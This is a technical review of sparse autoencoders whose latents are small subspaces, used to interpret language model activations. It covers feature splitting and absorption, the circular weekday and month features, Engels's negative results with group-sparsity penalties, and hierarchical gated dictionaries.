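# Sparse autoencoders with subspace-valued latents for language model activations

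## Directions, circles and the idea of a latent that is a subspace

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activations of a language model to break them into parts that a person can interpret. The standard kind has a dictionary of learned directions and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them, each multiplied by a single number. Since 2024, when the first attempts on GPT-2 appeared, several groups have tried dictionaries whose entries are small subspaces of two, three or somewhat more dimensions. Each entry has its own coordinates and a single gate that switches the whole entry on or off. The groups use subspaces because language models represent some concepts, such as the days of the week, on a circle, which does not fit along a single direction.

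*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) traces the mathematics of subspace-valued latents to vision research around 2000 that learned subspaces from natural images, and to the group lasso of 2006, a statistical method that keeps or discards variables in groups.

### The standard sparse autoencoder

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each. Every layer computes something from this vector and adds the result to it instead of replacing it, which is why researchers call the vector the residual stream (*The Transformer Cookbook*, 2025). It has 768 entries in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model used in much of this work, and 4,096 in the larger Mistral 7B.

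Single entries of an activation vector are rarely interpretable on their own. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents far more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction. These directions overlap, but the overlaps cause little interference because only a few features are present on any one token. If this is right, finding a model's features requires finding their directions.

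Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, did this for a one-layer transformer, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 directions for a layer of 512 neurons. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, applied the same design to the residual streams of GPT-2 small and GPT-4. In their notation it takes two lines:

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

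x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

Here x is the activation. The encoder multiplies it by a matrix, adds a constant, and applies a ReLU, which sets every negative result to zero. The result is the code z, a long list of non-negative numbers, most of them zero. The decoder multiplies each column of W_dec by its number in the code and adds up the results to get x̂, the reconstruction. A latent is one entry of the code together with its column, which gives the latent's direction. A latent with the value 3 contributes three times its direction, and no latent can contribute a negative multiple of its direction.

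Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the L1 penalty, where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the code's entries. The penalty pushes most entries to zero, and λ sets its strength. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, point out that the decoder columns must have a fixed length, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the code and lengthening the columns. They also describe a side effect called shrinkage, in which the penalty makes latent values too small. For example, if a single latent's correct value is 1 and λ is 1, the loss is (1 − z)² + z, which is smallest at z = 1/2, half the correct value.

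Gao and colleagues avoided this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest entries of the code, a rule known as TopK. This rule sets the number of active latents directly, and they used it to train a dictionary of 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations. Rajamanoharan and colleagues kept the penalty but used separate computations in the encoder to select the active latents and to estimate their strengths, applying the penalty only to the selection.

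### Splitting and absorption

Latents do not always match features one to one. In a dictionary of 512 latents, Bricken and colleagues found one for base64 text (binary data written as letters and digits). In a dictionary of 4,096 they found three. One fired mostly on letters, one mostly on digits, and the third on base64 strings that encode ordinary text. In a dictionary of 16,384 they found many more. They called this feature splitting. The term now also covers the case that matters most for subspaces, where a single multidimensional feature is spread over many latents, each covering part of its range.

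Splitting can be harmless. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found one latent for tokens beginning with a lower-case "l" and another for those beginning with a capital "L", which a researcher can easily recombine. Their main finding is a more serious problem. In a dictionary for Google's Gemma 2 2B, one latent appeared to detect tokens that start with S, but it did not fire on "short". A second latent, which fires on variants of that word, supplied the missing information. Its direction was only about a fifth as well aligned with "starts with S" as the main latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount. When the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from this second latent, switching the latent off no longer significantly affected the model's spelling answers.

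Chanin and colleagues called this absorption. A feature's main latents fire weakly or not at all on some inputs because other latents represent the feature there. Pressure for sparsity causes this. The word "short" always starts with S, so if the latent for "short" also represents "starts with S", the autoencoder can fire one latent instead of two without losing accuracy. Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect in a toy model with four features in orthogonal directions. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When feature 1 could occur only alongside feature 0, the latent for feature 0 stopped firing whenever feature 1 was present. They also found absorption in every one of the hundreds of language-model autoencoders they tested.

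All four toy features were single directions, so absorption can occur without circles or planes. It requires only a hierarchy among the features, which a dictionary of subspaces does not remove.

### The circles of weekdays and months

Are there features that a single direction cannot hold? Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, a paper that first circulated in 2024, began by fixing what would count as one. Any two unrelated features become a "two-dimensional feature" if one simply lists them together, so the definition has to exclude such pairs. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into parts a and b in one of two ways:

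- The parts are statistically independent, so that p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). Latitude and longitude might be like this.
- The feature is a mixture of distributions that never occur together, at least one of them lower-dimensional. The breed of a dog might be like this, if each breed has its own direction and only one is ever active.

An irreducible multidimensional feature is one that no rotation or shift can split in either way.

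Real activations never meet such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues replaced them with two scores for clouds of points in a plane. The separability index is the mutual information between the two coordinates, in bits, minimized over rotations of the plane. A high value means that no choice of axes makes the coordinates independent. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fits inside one narrow band across the plane, and a low value is evidence of irreducibility.

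Engels and colleagues used feature splitting to find candidates. A dictionary with only two latents for a circle must fire both on nearly every point. With more latents, it can place directions all around the circle and fire only the nearest few, which lowers the sparsity penalty. In their toy experiment on a single circle, the sparsity loss fell from 1.93 with two latents to about 1.27 with ten. The ten directions differed between training runs because no position on a circle is better than any other. Neighbouring directions still point nearly the same way, so after training they looked for groups of similar decoder columns. For each group, they ran activations through the autoencoder with every latent outside the group set to zero, then plotted the result along its principal components.

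In GPT-2 small, they took an existing autoencoder on layer 7 with roughly 25,000 latents, sorted the latents into 1,000 clusters, and inspected about half by hand. Three clusters showed circles in the right order: weekdays, months, and the years of the twentieth century. These clusters ranked 9th, 28th and 15th respectively on the two scores combined. The weekday cluster had a separability index of 0.95 bits and a mixture index of 0.475. That mixture index is not especially low. Nearly half the points fit in one narrow band, presumably because they gather at seven corners and leave the rest of the circle empty. In Mistral 7B, they trained their own autoencoders, inspected about 2,000 of 2,700 clusters from layer 8, and again found weekdays and months. Tokens for "winter" fell between December and January. Nothing else they looked at was clearly irreducible.

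The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components. The first component tracked intensity, and the circle grew wider along it, so the whole shape is closer to a cone, and a subspace would need three dimensions to contain it.

A shape in a plot may play no part in a model's computation, so Engels and colleagues also intervened on the activations. They gave models 49 weekday prompts, such as "Two days from Monday is", and 144 similar prompts for months. Mistral 7B answered 31 of the weekday prompts and 125 of the month prompts correctly, and Meta's Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. They then fitted a linear map from the activation at the day or month token to a point on a circle, replaced that point with the one for a different day or month, and set the rest of the activation to its average over the prompts. In the early layers, this shifted the answers almost as much as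 replacing the entire activation did. When they moved the point across the whole disc in Mistral, the answer depended on the angle.

Engels and colleagues also repeated the weekday intervention in Mistral inside the plane that the autoencoder and clustering had found without labels. They measured the gap between the model's scores for the original answer and the new one, where a more negative number means a stronger effect. At layer 8, the gap was −2.01 for the clustered plane and −2.58 for a circle fitted directly to the prompts. When both were moved to layer 6 without refitting, the gap was −2.32 for the clustered plane and 0.03 for the fitted circle. The clustered plane therefore had a slightly weaker effect at layer 8 but transferred much better to layer 6.

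Weekdays and months have been the standard test for subspace designs ever since, because they are the closest thing to a known right answer. The test is limited, since it rests on two or three features and the evidence that models compute with them comes from Mistral and Llama. GPT-2 small has the circles too, but it solved only 8 of the 49 weekday prompts and 10 of the 144 month prompts, so there was little computation to intervene on. A block that recovers the weekday circle in GPT-2 has found a shape that is certainly in the activations, but nobody has shown by intervention that the model uses it.

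There is also a case for keeping ordinary latents. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom looked for ordinary latents that fire together on the same token in GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, and found clusters that are easier to interpret jointly than one latent at a time. But they also found that these clusters became smaller and rarer as the dictionaries grew, and suggest that the phenomenon may be limited to small dictionaries with coarse latents. Because they studied latents that fire together, their result doesn't settle what happens to a circle, which a large dictionary can cover with many directions that mostly fire alone.

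### A latent with several coordinates

Clustering puts a subspace back together after training has broken it up. The alternative is to build the subspace into the dictionary. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a version simple enough to serve as the general pattern. A block is a latent with r decoder columns, which form a matrix D_k. The encoder computes r coordinates for it, z_k, and if the block is open it adds D_k z_k to the reconstruction:

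x̂ = Σ D_k z_k, summed over the open blocks

The number r is the block width. An ordinary latent is a block of width 1 whose value cannot be negative.

A gate selects which blocks are open. In Dalili and Mahdavi's design, it computes the length of each coordinate vector, ‖z_k‖, called the block norm, and opens the s blocks with the largest norms. Other designs learn a separate score for each block, much as Rajamanoharan and colleagues did for single directions. In both cases, sparsity applies to the choice of blocks, not to the coordinates inside an open block. Fel and colleagues describe this as separating which factors are present from where the activation lies within each factor. The scalar budget, the number of coordinates that may be non-zero on a token, is s times the block width r. Dalili and Mahdavi's main GPT-2 dictionary opens 20 blocks of width 6, giving a budget of 120.

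The columns of a block are only a set of axes, and another set does equally well. Let Q be any rotation of the r coordinates, so that QᵀQ is the identity. Replace z_k by Q z_k and D_k by D_k Qᵀ. The contribution becomes

(D_k Qᵀ)(Q z_k) = D_k z_k,

which is what it was before. The squared norm is (Q z_k)ᵀ(Q z_k) = z_kᵀz_k, also unchanged, so a gate that compares norms opens the same blocks. The reconstruction error is identical too, and training on it has no reason to prefer one set of axes over another. This is why Fel and colleagues treat the subspace itself as the unit. Asking what the second coordinate of a block means is like asking what "north-east" means on a map that anyone may turn.

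The freedom covers rotations and reflections, but not stretching. Multiplying z_k by ten and dividing D_k by ten leaves the block's contribution unchanged but makes the norm of z_k ten times larger, which would move the block up the gate's ranking. The norm equals the length of the contribution only if the columns of D_k are perpendicular to each other and have length one.

### Seven days in one block

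Suppose a block of width 2 has columns d₁ and d₂ of that kind, and the weekdays are evenly spaced on a unit circle in its plane. Monday is at angle 0, and each following day is 360/7 degrees further round. Wednesday is at 2·360/7 ≈ 102.9 degrees, with coordinates (cos 102.9°, sin 102.9°) ≈ (−0.22, 0.97), so its contribution is −0.22 d₁ + 0.97 d₂.

| Day | Angle | Coordinates | Norm | Sum of absolute values |
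|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0° | (1.00, 0.00) | 1 | 1.00 |
| Tuesday | 51.4° | (0.62, 0.78) | 1 | 1.41 |
| Wednesday | 102.9° | (−0.22, 0.97) | 1 | 1.20 |
| Thursday | 154.3° | (−0.90, 0.43) | 1 | 1.33 |
| Friday | 205.7° | (−0.90, −0.43) | 1 | 1.33 |
| Saturday | 257.1° | (−0.22, −0.97) | 1 | 1.20 |
| Sunday | 308.6° | (0.62, −0.78) | 1 | 1.41 |

The norm is 1 for every day, so it indicates that some weekday is present, and the coordinates indicate which one. If we rotate the axes so that Wednesday lies on the first, Wednesday becomes (1, 0) and Monday becomes (−0.22, −0.97). The norms and the distances between days don't change.

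A standard dictionary would more likely hold seven latents, one pointing at each day. On a token that names a day, this takes one active number where the block takes two. But the code does not show how the days are related. No latent fires for days of the week in general, and the activations do not show that Wednesday is nearer to Thursday than to Sunday. A researcher has to recover that by comparing decoder columns, as Engels and colleagues did. The seven latents are also less suited to points between days, which occur in Mistral when a phrase puts an event very late on a given day and its representation lands part of the way towards the next. For a point halfway between Monday and Tuesday, the Monday latent alone leaves an error of length 0.43, so 19% of the squared length is lost. Monday and Tuesday together, at about 0.55 each, reproduce the point exactly, but then two "day" latents are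 active for one moment in the week. The block represents the same point as (0.90, 0.43), with norm 1 as before.

Non-negative latents can also cover the plane with the four directions d₁, −d₁, d₂ and −d₂ (three spaced 120 degrees apart would also suffice). These four reconstruct Wednesday exactly, as 0.22 of −d₁ plus 0.97 of d₂. But the −d₁ latent fires on Wednesday, Thursday, Friday and Saturday, a set that depends entirely on where the axes happen to lie. Each latent also has its own gate, so a TopK rule may keep the 0.97 and drop the 0.22 when it allows too few active latents to keep both. The L1 penalty, in the last column of the table, is 41% higher for Tuesday than for Monday, though the two differ only in their angle to the axes. Extra directions between the axes would reduce the penalty, and Dalili and Mahdavi have since proved a general result of this kind.

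Grouping columns into a block does not solve these problems by itself. If the encoder still applies a ReLU to each coordinate, the block can reach only the quarter of the plane where both coordinates are non-negative, which contains only two of the seven days, Monday and Tuesday. Fel and colleagues object to coordinate-wise ReLUs because they confine a block to a cone, whereas signed coordinates would give it the whole subspace. The toy autoencoder of Engels and colleagues, which had two latents and nothing else to represent, avoided this limit by using its constant term to shift the circle. But in a full dictionary the same constant applies to every token, including those unrelated to the days of the week.

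## 2024: group penalties tried on synthetic circles and GPT-2

In the summer of 2024, Joshua Engels, Logan Riggs and Jannik Brinkmann tried to train an autoencoder that would find multidimensional features without the clustering step that Engels and colleagues had needed to find the circles in GPT-2. They lost interest after about three months because the results were not compelling, and published nothing at the time. Engels wrote the project up in 2025 as *Negative Results on Group SAEs*, after several other researchers had expressed interest in building such autoencoders. He mainly describes his own experiments. Riggs also worked on circuits, the chains of computation that connect features across layers, and Brinkmann tried other ways of learning the groups.

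### A penalty that charges by the group

The three kept the standard autoencoder and changed its sparsity penalty. They split the latents into groups of equal size, took the Euclidean length of each group's values, and added up the lengths:

λ Σ_g ‖z_g‖₂, with ‖z_g‖₂ = √(z_g1² + … + z_gr²)

Here z_g is the list of values in group g, and r is the number of latents in the group. If every group has one latent, this is the ordinary L1 penalty. In larger groups, two active latents cost less when they share a group than when they don't. With λ set to 1, the penalties are:

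| Values of the two latents | Same group | Different groups |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 and 4 | 5 | 7 |
| 1 and 1 | 1.41 | 2 |
| 3 and 0.1 | 3.002 | 3.1 |

The group penalty equals the L1 penalty when a latent fires alone, and is lower by as much as 29% when both latents fire equally strongly. The last row shows that once one latent in a group is on, a small value in the other adds almost nothing to the penalty. *Learning Hierarchical and Topographic Dictionaries with Structured Sparsity* (2011), which applied such penalties to image patches, explains that the sum over groups acts like an L1 penalty and pushes whole groups to zero, while the length taken inside a group does not push individual values to zero. Training can therefore lower the loss by putting latents that often fire together into the same group. The hope was that such latents would span a meaningful plane.

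The penalty came from earlier dictionary-learning work, and Engels mostly followed a paper that had tried it on images of handwritten digits and on photographs. His groups were looser than the blocks in the last section because they had no shared gate, so either latent could fire without the other. The latents' values also could not be negative.

An earlier design, described in *On the convergence of group-sparse autoencoders* (Theodosis, Tankala and colleagues, 2021), avoided both limits by applying a threshold to the whole group. If a group's length ‖z_g‖₂ is at most λ, the encoder sets all its values to zero. Otherwise, it multiplies them all by 1 − λ/‖z_g‖₂. With λ = 1, a group with values (−3, 4) has length 5 and becomes (−2.4, 3.2), which keeps its direction, including the negative sign. An ordinary ReLU would have changed the direction by turning the group into (0, 4).

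### 1,600 circles in 200 dimensions

Engels first tested the idea on artificial data in which he knew the right answer. He placed 1,600 closed curves in a 200-dimensional space, each made of the points

a cos θ + b sin θ,

where a and b are random unit vectors. These are strictly ellipses, because a and b are not exactly perpendicular. But two random directions in 200 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.07, so the ellipses are nearly circles. To make each data point, he included every circle independently with probability 1/100, picked a random point on each included circle, and added the points together. A data point therefore combined 16 circles on average. All the planes together would need 3,200 dimensions to avoid overlapping, which is 16 times what the space has.

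He began with two standard autoencoders, with 12,800 and 25,600 latents, or 8 and 16 per circle. By his count a plane needs four directions, since latents cannot be negative. Both autoencoders found the circles, in the sense that their decoder vectors lost less than 0.01 of their length when he projected them into the circles' planes. The number of active latents was also close to the best possible, but the reconstructions recovered only about half of the variance.

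The larger dictionary learned about twice as many directions per plane as the smaller one, a clear case of feature splitting. The circles were the same in both runs, so the number of latents per circle depended only on the size of the dictionary. Engels wanted a grouped autoencoder that would learn four directions per plane at any dictionary size.

He then trained autoencoders with groups of width 2. The penalty brought related latents together, with the two vectors in each group ending up in the same true plane, but two things went wrong.

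The first was that both vectors in a group became copies of each other, which lowers the penalty. Suppose a group has to produce a contribution of length 1 in some direction. A single latent pointing that way needs the value 1, and the penalty is 1. Two identical latents can each take the value 0.5, which gives the same contribution for a penalty of √(0.25 + 0.25) ≈ 0.71. If the two vectors are at an angle φ and the target lies halfway between them, the penalty is 1/(√2 cos(φ/2)). This falls from 1 at 90 degrees to 0.82 at 60 degrees and 0.71 at 0 degrees, so minimizing the penalty pushes the angle toward 0.

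Engels fixed this with an extra loss term. For every pair of vectors in a group, he took the dot product, applied a ReLU, and added the result to the loss. The penalty is largest for identical unit vectors, whose dot product is 1, and zero for vectors that are perpendicular or more than 90 degrees apart. With this term, the vectors in each group became perpendicular. In some runs he also added a threshold.

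The second problem, which the three never really solved, was that training assigned several groups to each plane. The circles were therefore still split, but among groups instead of single latents.

Engels does not explain the result, but non-negative values make it hard to avoid. They confine each group to the cone between its two vectors, so one group can never cover a circle. Fel and colleagues later objected to this limit.

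The penalty can also be lower with more groups than the minimum. For example, two groups are enough to reconstruct a unit circle with perpendicular axes d₁ and d₂ exactly, one holding d₁ and d₂ and the other holding −d₁ and −d₂. Points in two opposite quarters of the circle need only one group and have a penalty of 1. Points in the other two quarters need one latent from each group, so their penalty is the sum of the two latents' values, which averages 4/π ≈ 1.27. The average over the whole circle is 1.14. With four groups, one for each quarter, every point has a penalty of 1. Doubling the number of groups therefore lowers the average penalty by about 12%, and no other term in the loss penalises the extra groups. Signed values would remove this incentive, because a single group would cover the whole circle with a penalty of 1.

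### Layer 7 of GPT-2

The next test used real activations from the same layer of GPT-2 in which Engels and colleagues had found the circles of weekdays, months and years. At equal sparsity, the grouped autoencoder explained slightly more variance than a standard ReLU autoencoder and had a slightly higher CE score. This score measures how well the model still predicts text when reconstructions replace its activations, from 0% for activations set to zero to 100% for the originals. Engels was unsure whether to expect or even want such an improvement, and pointed out that ReLU autoencoders already performed much worse than the best designs.

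He also tried grouped versions of gated and TopK autoencoders. Neither showed the same improvement, and TopK worked especially badly.

This pattern may arise because the group penalty causes less shrinkage than the L1 penalty, a possibility Engels does not discuss. If two latents have perpendicular vectors and correct values of 1, and λ is 1, the L1 penalty shrinks each latent to 0.5, for a total squared error of 0.5. The group penalty shrinks the pair's combined length by 0.5, from 1.41 to 0.91, for a squared error of 0.25. It therefore halves the error from shrinkage whenever the two latents in a pair fire equally. Gated and TopK autoencoders were built to avoid shrinkage, so they would gain little from the group penalty. If this is right, the better reconstruction does not show that the groups matched real planes in the activations.

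Many groups contained two related latents with a very high Jaccard similarity, which is the number of tokens on which both fire divided by the number on which at least one fires. This is weak evidence of a multidimensional feature, because the penalty encourages latents in a group to fire together. A full circle would also give a much lower similarity. If two perpendicular latents each fired on half of an evenly filled circle, both would fire on a quarter of it and at least one on three quarters, for a Jaccard similarity of 1/3. A value near 1 suggests that the two latents are near copies or that the group covers only one sector of a plane.

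The evidence on splitting was mixed too. The highest cosine similarities between decoder vectors were lower in the grouped dictionary than in the ReLU autoencoder, which would suggest less splitting. But the grouped dictionary contained many duplicated features, so Engels drew little from this. Some of the planes spanned by individual groups seemed fairly interpretable to him, but he saw no very interesting structure in them. He thought clustering the latents of an ordinary dictionary might well have found the same examples.

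For a more specific test, he took sentences from the Pile, a large collection of text, that ended in the name of a month, and found the 25 latents that responded most to them. He then reconstructed the activations from those latents alone and plotted the result along its principal components. The months formed a circle in the third and fourth components, but they also did so with the standard autoencoder, so the circle can't be credited to grouping the latents.

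The latents that made up the circle did differ. In the standard dictionary, most of them fired on a single month and pointed at that month's cluster of activations, while many of the grouped latents fired on several neighbouring months. Engels suggests that the grouped latents may have been learning the plane more than the individual months. About half of the 25 grouped latents also shared a group with another of the 25. Random pairing would almost never produce this in a dictionary of thousands of latents, so the penalty had clearly captured something about how months relate.

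However, the 25 latents were not all in one group. If 12 of them formed 6 complete pairs and the other 13 had partners outside the 25, the circle was spread over 19 groups. Engels reports that both kinds of autoencoder needed many latents to span the weekday and month planes. A single block holding the whole circle of months appeared only later, in Dalili and Mahdavi's work on Mistral 7B.

### Trying to learn the groups

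All of these experiments grouped the latents into fixed pairs before training (1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on). Engels saw problems with this. Some features may need more than two dimensions, and most may need only one. A latent may also belong in more than one group. For example, the weekdays form a circle in two principal components but also vary along others. It is unclear whether a dictionary should learn a separate Monday latent for each of these structures or let one Monday latent belong to several groups.

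Work on images had already allowed groups to overlap. *Fast approximations to structured sparse coding and applications to object classification* (2012) describes an algorithm that learns the groups as well as the dictionary. From 500,000 small image patches, it learned a dictionary of 256 elements and 512 groups of five elements each. The median element belonged to 6 groups, 47 elements belonged to only one, and 15 belonged to more than 30. The elements that belonged to many groups were mostly coarse patterns that many patches share.

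A deeper problem is that the penalty favors having related latents in the same group but does nothing to move them there. Engels showed this on synthetic data. He trained an autoencoder, then shuffled its vectors so that they were no longer in the right groups. When he resumed training, it could not rearrange them.

For example, suppose one circle has the directions a₁ and a₂ and another has b₁ and b₂, but the groups are {a₁, b₁} and {a₂, b₂}. A point on the first circle with values 1 and 1 then has a penalty of 2 instead of 1.41. To correct the groups, the latents holding b₁ and a₂ would have to swap directions. Gradient descent changes vectors only a little at a time, and if these two rotate directly towards their new positions, they coincide halfway. The dictionary can then no longer represent a₂ and b₁ separately, and it loses half of the squared length of any contribution along either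 one. The reconstruction error rises long before the penalty falls, so training leaves the wrong groups in place.

The groups formed correctly in the original synthetic runs. Engels thought this was because the data were simple enough for the autoencoder to learn the vectors in groups from the start, and he was less confident that this would happen on text.

The mathematical guarantees for group-sparse autoencoders do not cover this case. Theodosis and colleagues proved that gradient descent brings a dictionary close to the true one, but their proof assumes that every group starts near its true counterpart and consists of perpendicular unit vectors. Their simulation had 500 groups of width 2 in 950 dimensions, with three groups active at a time. They started from a heavily perturbed copy of the true dictionary, with an average correlation of about 0.15 between matching columns. That correlation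 is weak but still indicates which column belongs where, and they chose this starting point partly to avoid permuted columns. From there, the grouped autoencoder got closer to the true dictionary than an ordinary sparse autoencoder did.

Engels's data were also far more crowded. The proof by Theodosis and colleagues needs a threshold that separates active groups from inactive ones. With 16 equally strong active groups of width 2, and even with a perfect start, such a threshold is guaranteed only if no direction in one plane has a cosine above 1/16, or about 0.06, with a direction in another. Two random directions in 200 dimensions typically exceed that. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the ordinary autoencoders found the planes without it, but the theory did not guarantee that a grouped one would too.

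The three came up with several ways to let training choose the groups:

- The simplest was to stop every so often and reassign latents to groups according to their Jaccard similarity. This would address the shuffling problem directly, and Engels thought it worth trying, but they never did.
- Brinkmann proposed treating any run of consecutive active latents as a group. If latents 4, 5, 6 and 20 fired on a token, the first three would form one group and the last would stand alone. Groups could then have any size. Engels believes that Brinkmann tried this and that it was not very promising.
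- A softer version would give every pair of active latents an affinity that declines with the distance between their positions in the dictionary.
- Engels's favourite was a "group space", in which training would learn a position for each latent in one or two dimensions, and latents would count as grouped if their positions were close. Gradients could then move a latent gradually towards its partners. This separates the choice of group from the latent's strength, much as a gated autoencoder separates selection from strength.

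A group space also needs a force that pushes latents apart, because otherwise they would all collect in one group. Computing the repulsion between each active latent and every latent in the dictionary takes a lot of compute. Nearby points can be found faster in one dimension, but it can be hard to move a point past another to join the point it should be grouped with on the far side.

Engels tested the forces on a toy problem before putting them into an autoencoder. He gave each of 100 items a position in a plane and trained the positions on sets of items that occurred together. The loss pulled items in the same set to within a distance of 0.1 and pushed all others at least 1 away. When only one pair occurred at a time, training grouped the items into the correct pairs. He then let each of the 50 pairs occur independently with probability 0.1, so an item appeared with its partner and, on average,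 about ten unrelated items. Partners still ended up close together, but the whole arrangement formed a ring because chance co-occurrences kept pulling unrelated pairs together.

Language model activations are closer to this second case, since many features are active on every token. Higher-dimensional spaces did not help. Engels does not report an autoencoder trained with a group space.

### Engels's doubts and the replies

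Looking back, Engels called the results negative because the autoencoders "don't seem to accomplish anything useful", not because they failed at a particular task. He thought there might still be a good idea in this area, but would not recommend the area to anyone without an intuition for what that idea was.

His most basic doubt was whether a dictionary is the right tool. In the embedding layer, a model looks up one fixed vector for each token in its vocabulary, so a dictionary with one latent per token reconstructs every vector perfectly with a single active latent. Yet the embeddings probably contain many more multidimensional structures than there are tokens, since the same word can take part in several. The weekday embeddings, for instance, look roughly circular. A loss that rewards sparse reconstruction does not favor representing any of these structures, because doing so can't improve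 on one latent per token.

This argument is strongest for the embeddings. In later layers, the vector for a word depends on its context, so no finite list of vectors reconstructs everything, though in GPT-2 a finite list may come close. In an online discussion of clustering, Engels reported a quick experiment that replaced each GPT-2 activation with the nearest of 3,072 cluster centres. This recovered about 87% of the variance, compared with about 95% for an autoencoder with 32 active latents. He warned that the result was preliminary, and he suspected that small models have mostly token-level features, which suit this kind of clustering, while activations in larger models more often belong to several clusters at once. If so, the benefit of subspaces was hard to show on GPT-2.

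He suggested that circuits, the approach that interested Riggs, might provide the answer. Such a method would examine how later layers use a set of directions, as well as whether those directions reconstruct an activation with a low sparsity penalty.

It was also unclear how to measure success. A group of related latents may have captured a real multidimensional feature or merely two one-dimensional features that often occur together. The circles provide only a few known answers, and the usual metrics don't resolve the question. In Engels's synthetic test, the standard dictionaries found the planes but recovered only half of the variance. Conversely, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built synthetic data with known features and found that three of four autoencoder designs recovered fewer than a tenth of them while explaining about 71% of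 the variance.

Even the weekday circle is now less certain as a known answer. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, studied it in Llama 3.1 8B, with further tests on Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL. They fitted a smooth ring through the average activations for the seven days and moved an early-layer activation around it in equal steps. The model's output changed little near each day and quickly between days, as if there were seven separate states. The change was smoother at layer 28, near the output, but they expected layers that late to represent the model's prediction more than the day itself.

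They then looked for inputs that would fill the gaps between days. Adding a clock time to a sentence moved the weekday's representation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" moved it by similar amounts. Pushing the activation along the ring towards the next day had almost no effect on the hour that the model predicted. In natural text, the activations also formed seven clusters with empty arcs between them. This weakens the earlier evidence from Mistral that phrases such as "very late" place a representation meaningfully between two days.

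The finding changes the interpretation of Engels's month experiment. If the months in GPT-2 small also form separate clusters, which Gupta and colleagues did not test, then ordinary latents that each point at one month describe the occupied parts of the plane quite well. A block would still have the advantage of showing the order of the months in its coordinates, but its ability to represent every point in between would matter much less. Splitting the circle into twelve latents would then be less clearly a mistake.

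Engels also thought that existing methods would be hard to beat. One was to cluster the latents of an ordinary dictionary after training, which had first found the circles. Another was the Matryoshka autoencoder, a set of nested dictionaries in which each smaller one must reconstruct the activation on its own. This encourages the first latents to represent general features and later ones to represent details. Neither method requires choosing group sizes in advance.

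Three readers replied to the write-up, with differing views. One thanked Engels for publishing negative results. Another had already concluded that compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, was poorly suited to finding such structures, and took the results as confirmation.

Only the third defended group sparsity. This reader had briefly tried using it to learn hierarchies of features, and had also struggled to make it work in toy settings and to choose the groups. They still thought there "must be something" in the idea, because researchers had studied it so thoroughly in sparse coding and it "clearly does work in theory". But theoretical results like those of Theodosis and colleagues take the groups as given, so they are less encouraging about the problem of choosing groups, where both had got stuck. The reader suggested learning one direction for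 each group and removing it from every member, so that whatever the members had in common would get its own latent.

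## 2025 to 2026: learned gates that open a small subspace

The last of these suggestions, giving whatever a group has in common its own latent, resembles a design from June 2025. In *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025) trained a two-level dictionary on Google's Gemma 2 2B. A top-level latent represents a general concept such as "dog". When it fires, it switches on its own small autoencoder, which picks out a more specific concept such as "corgi".

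The design follows 2024 work by Park and colleagues, who found that language models represent a category in two parts. A single direction encodes whether the category applies, and a low-dimensional subspace encodes which member is meant. Each member sits at a corner of a polytope, a flat-sided shape such as a triangle or a pyramid. The vector for "corgi" is the vector for "dog" plus a vector that distinguishes corgis from other dogs.

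### How the hierarchical autoencoder works

The autoencoder processes each token in four steps:

1. An ordinary encoder computes one value for every top-level latent and keeps the 32 largest.
2. For each of these 32 latents, a matrix Π_down maps the activation from Gemma's 2,304 dimensions down to 4 or 8.
3. A small autoencoder encodes the result with its own "sublatents" and keeps only the one with the largest value. It has 16 sublatents in the 4-dimensional version and 64 in the 8-dimensional version.
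4. A second matrix, Π_up, maps the small autoencoder's output back to 2,304 dimensions.

The reconstruction adds both levels together:

x̂ = Σ_j [z_j d_j + Π_j^up SAE_j(Π_j^down x)], summed over the 32 open latents

Here z_j is the value of top-level latent j, d_j is its direction, and SAE_j is its small autoencoder. Muchane and colleagues call each small autoencoder an expert, after mixture-of-experts models, which run only a few of their components on each input. Each expert is a block of width 4 or 8, and its top-level latent is the gate.

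An expert runs only on tokens that open its gate, so its sublatents learn only from those tokens. This avoids the problem Engels had in 2024, when training could not move related latents into the same group. The sublatents under "dog" can only learn how activations differ when "dog" is active, though those differences may not be about dogs.

The arrangement also saves compute. With 16,384 top-level latents, the top-level encoder needs about 38 million multiplications per token. Running 32 experts of width 4 adds about 0.6 million, or less than 2%, and all the experts together provide 262,144 sublatents. A flat dictionary with that many latents would need about 16 times as much computation to encode a token. However, the arrangement takes more storage, because each top-level latent comes with two extra matrices and a small autoencoder. The dictionary has about five times as many parameters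 as a flat one with 16,384 latents when the experts have width 4, and about nine times as many when they have width 8.

*Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* had already described a design with experts, which sends activations to different small autoencoders purely to save compute. Those experts were not meant to represent concepts, and Muchane and colleagues point out that the directions inside them did not cluster in any particular way.

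### Training the gate

Only the 32 largest latent values are kept, and a tiny change in one value usually doesn't change which ones those are. A score used only to select experts would therefore get no gradient from the reconstruction error. In the hierarchical autoencoder, the value z_j also multiplies the direction d_j in the reconstruction, so training can adjust z_j through that term.

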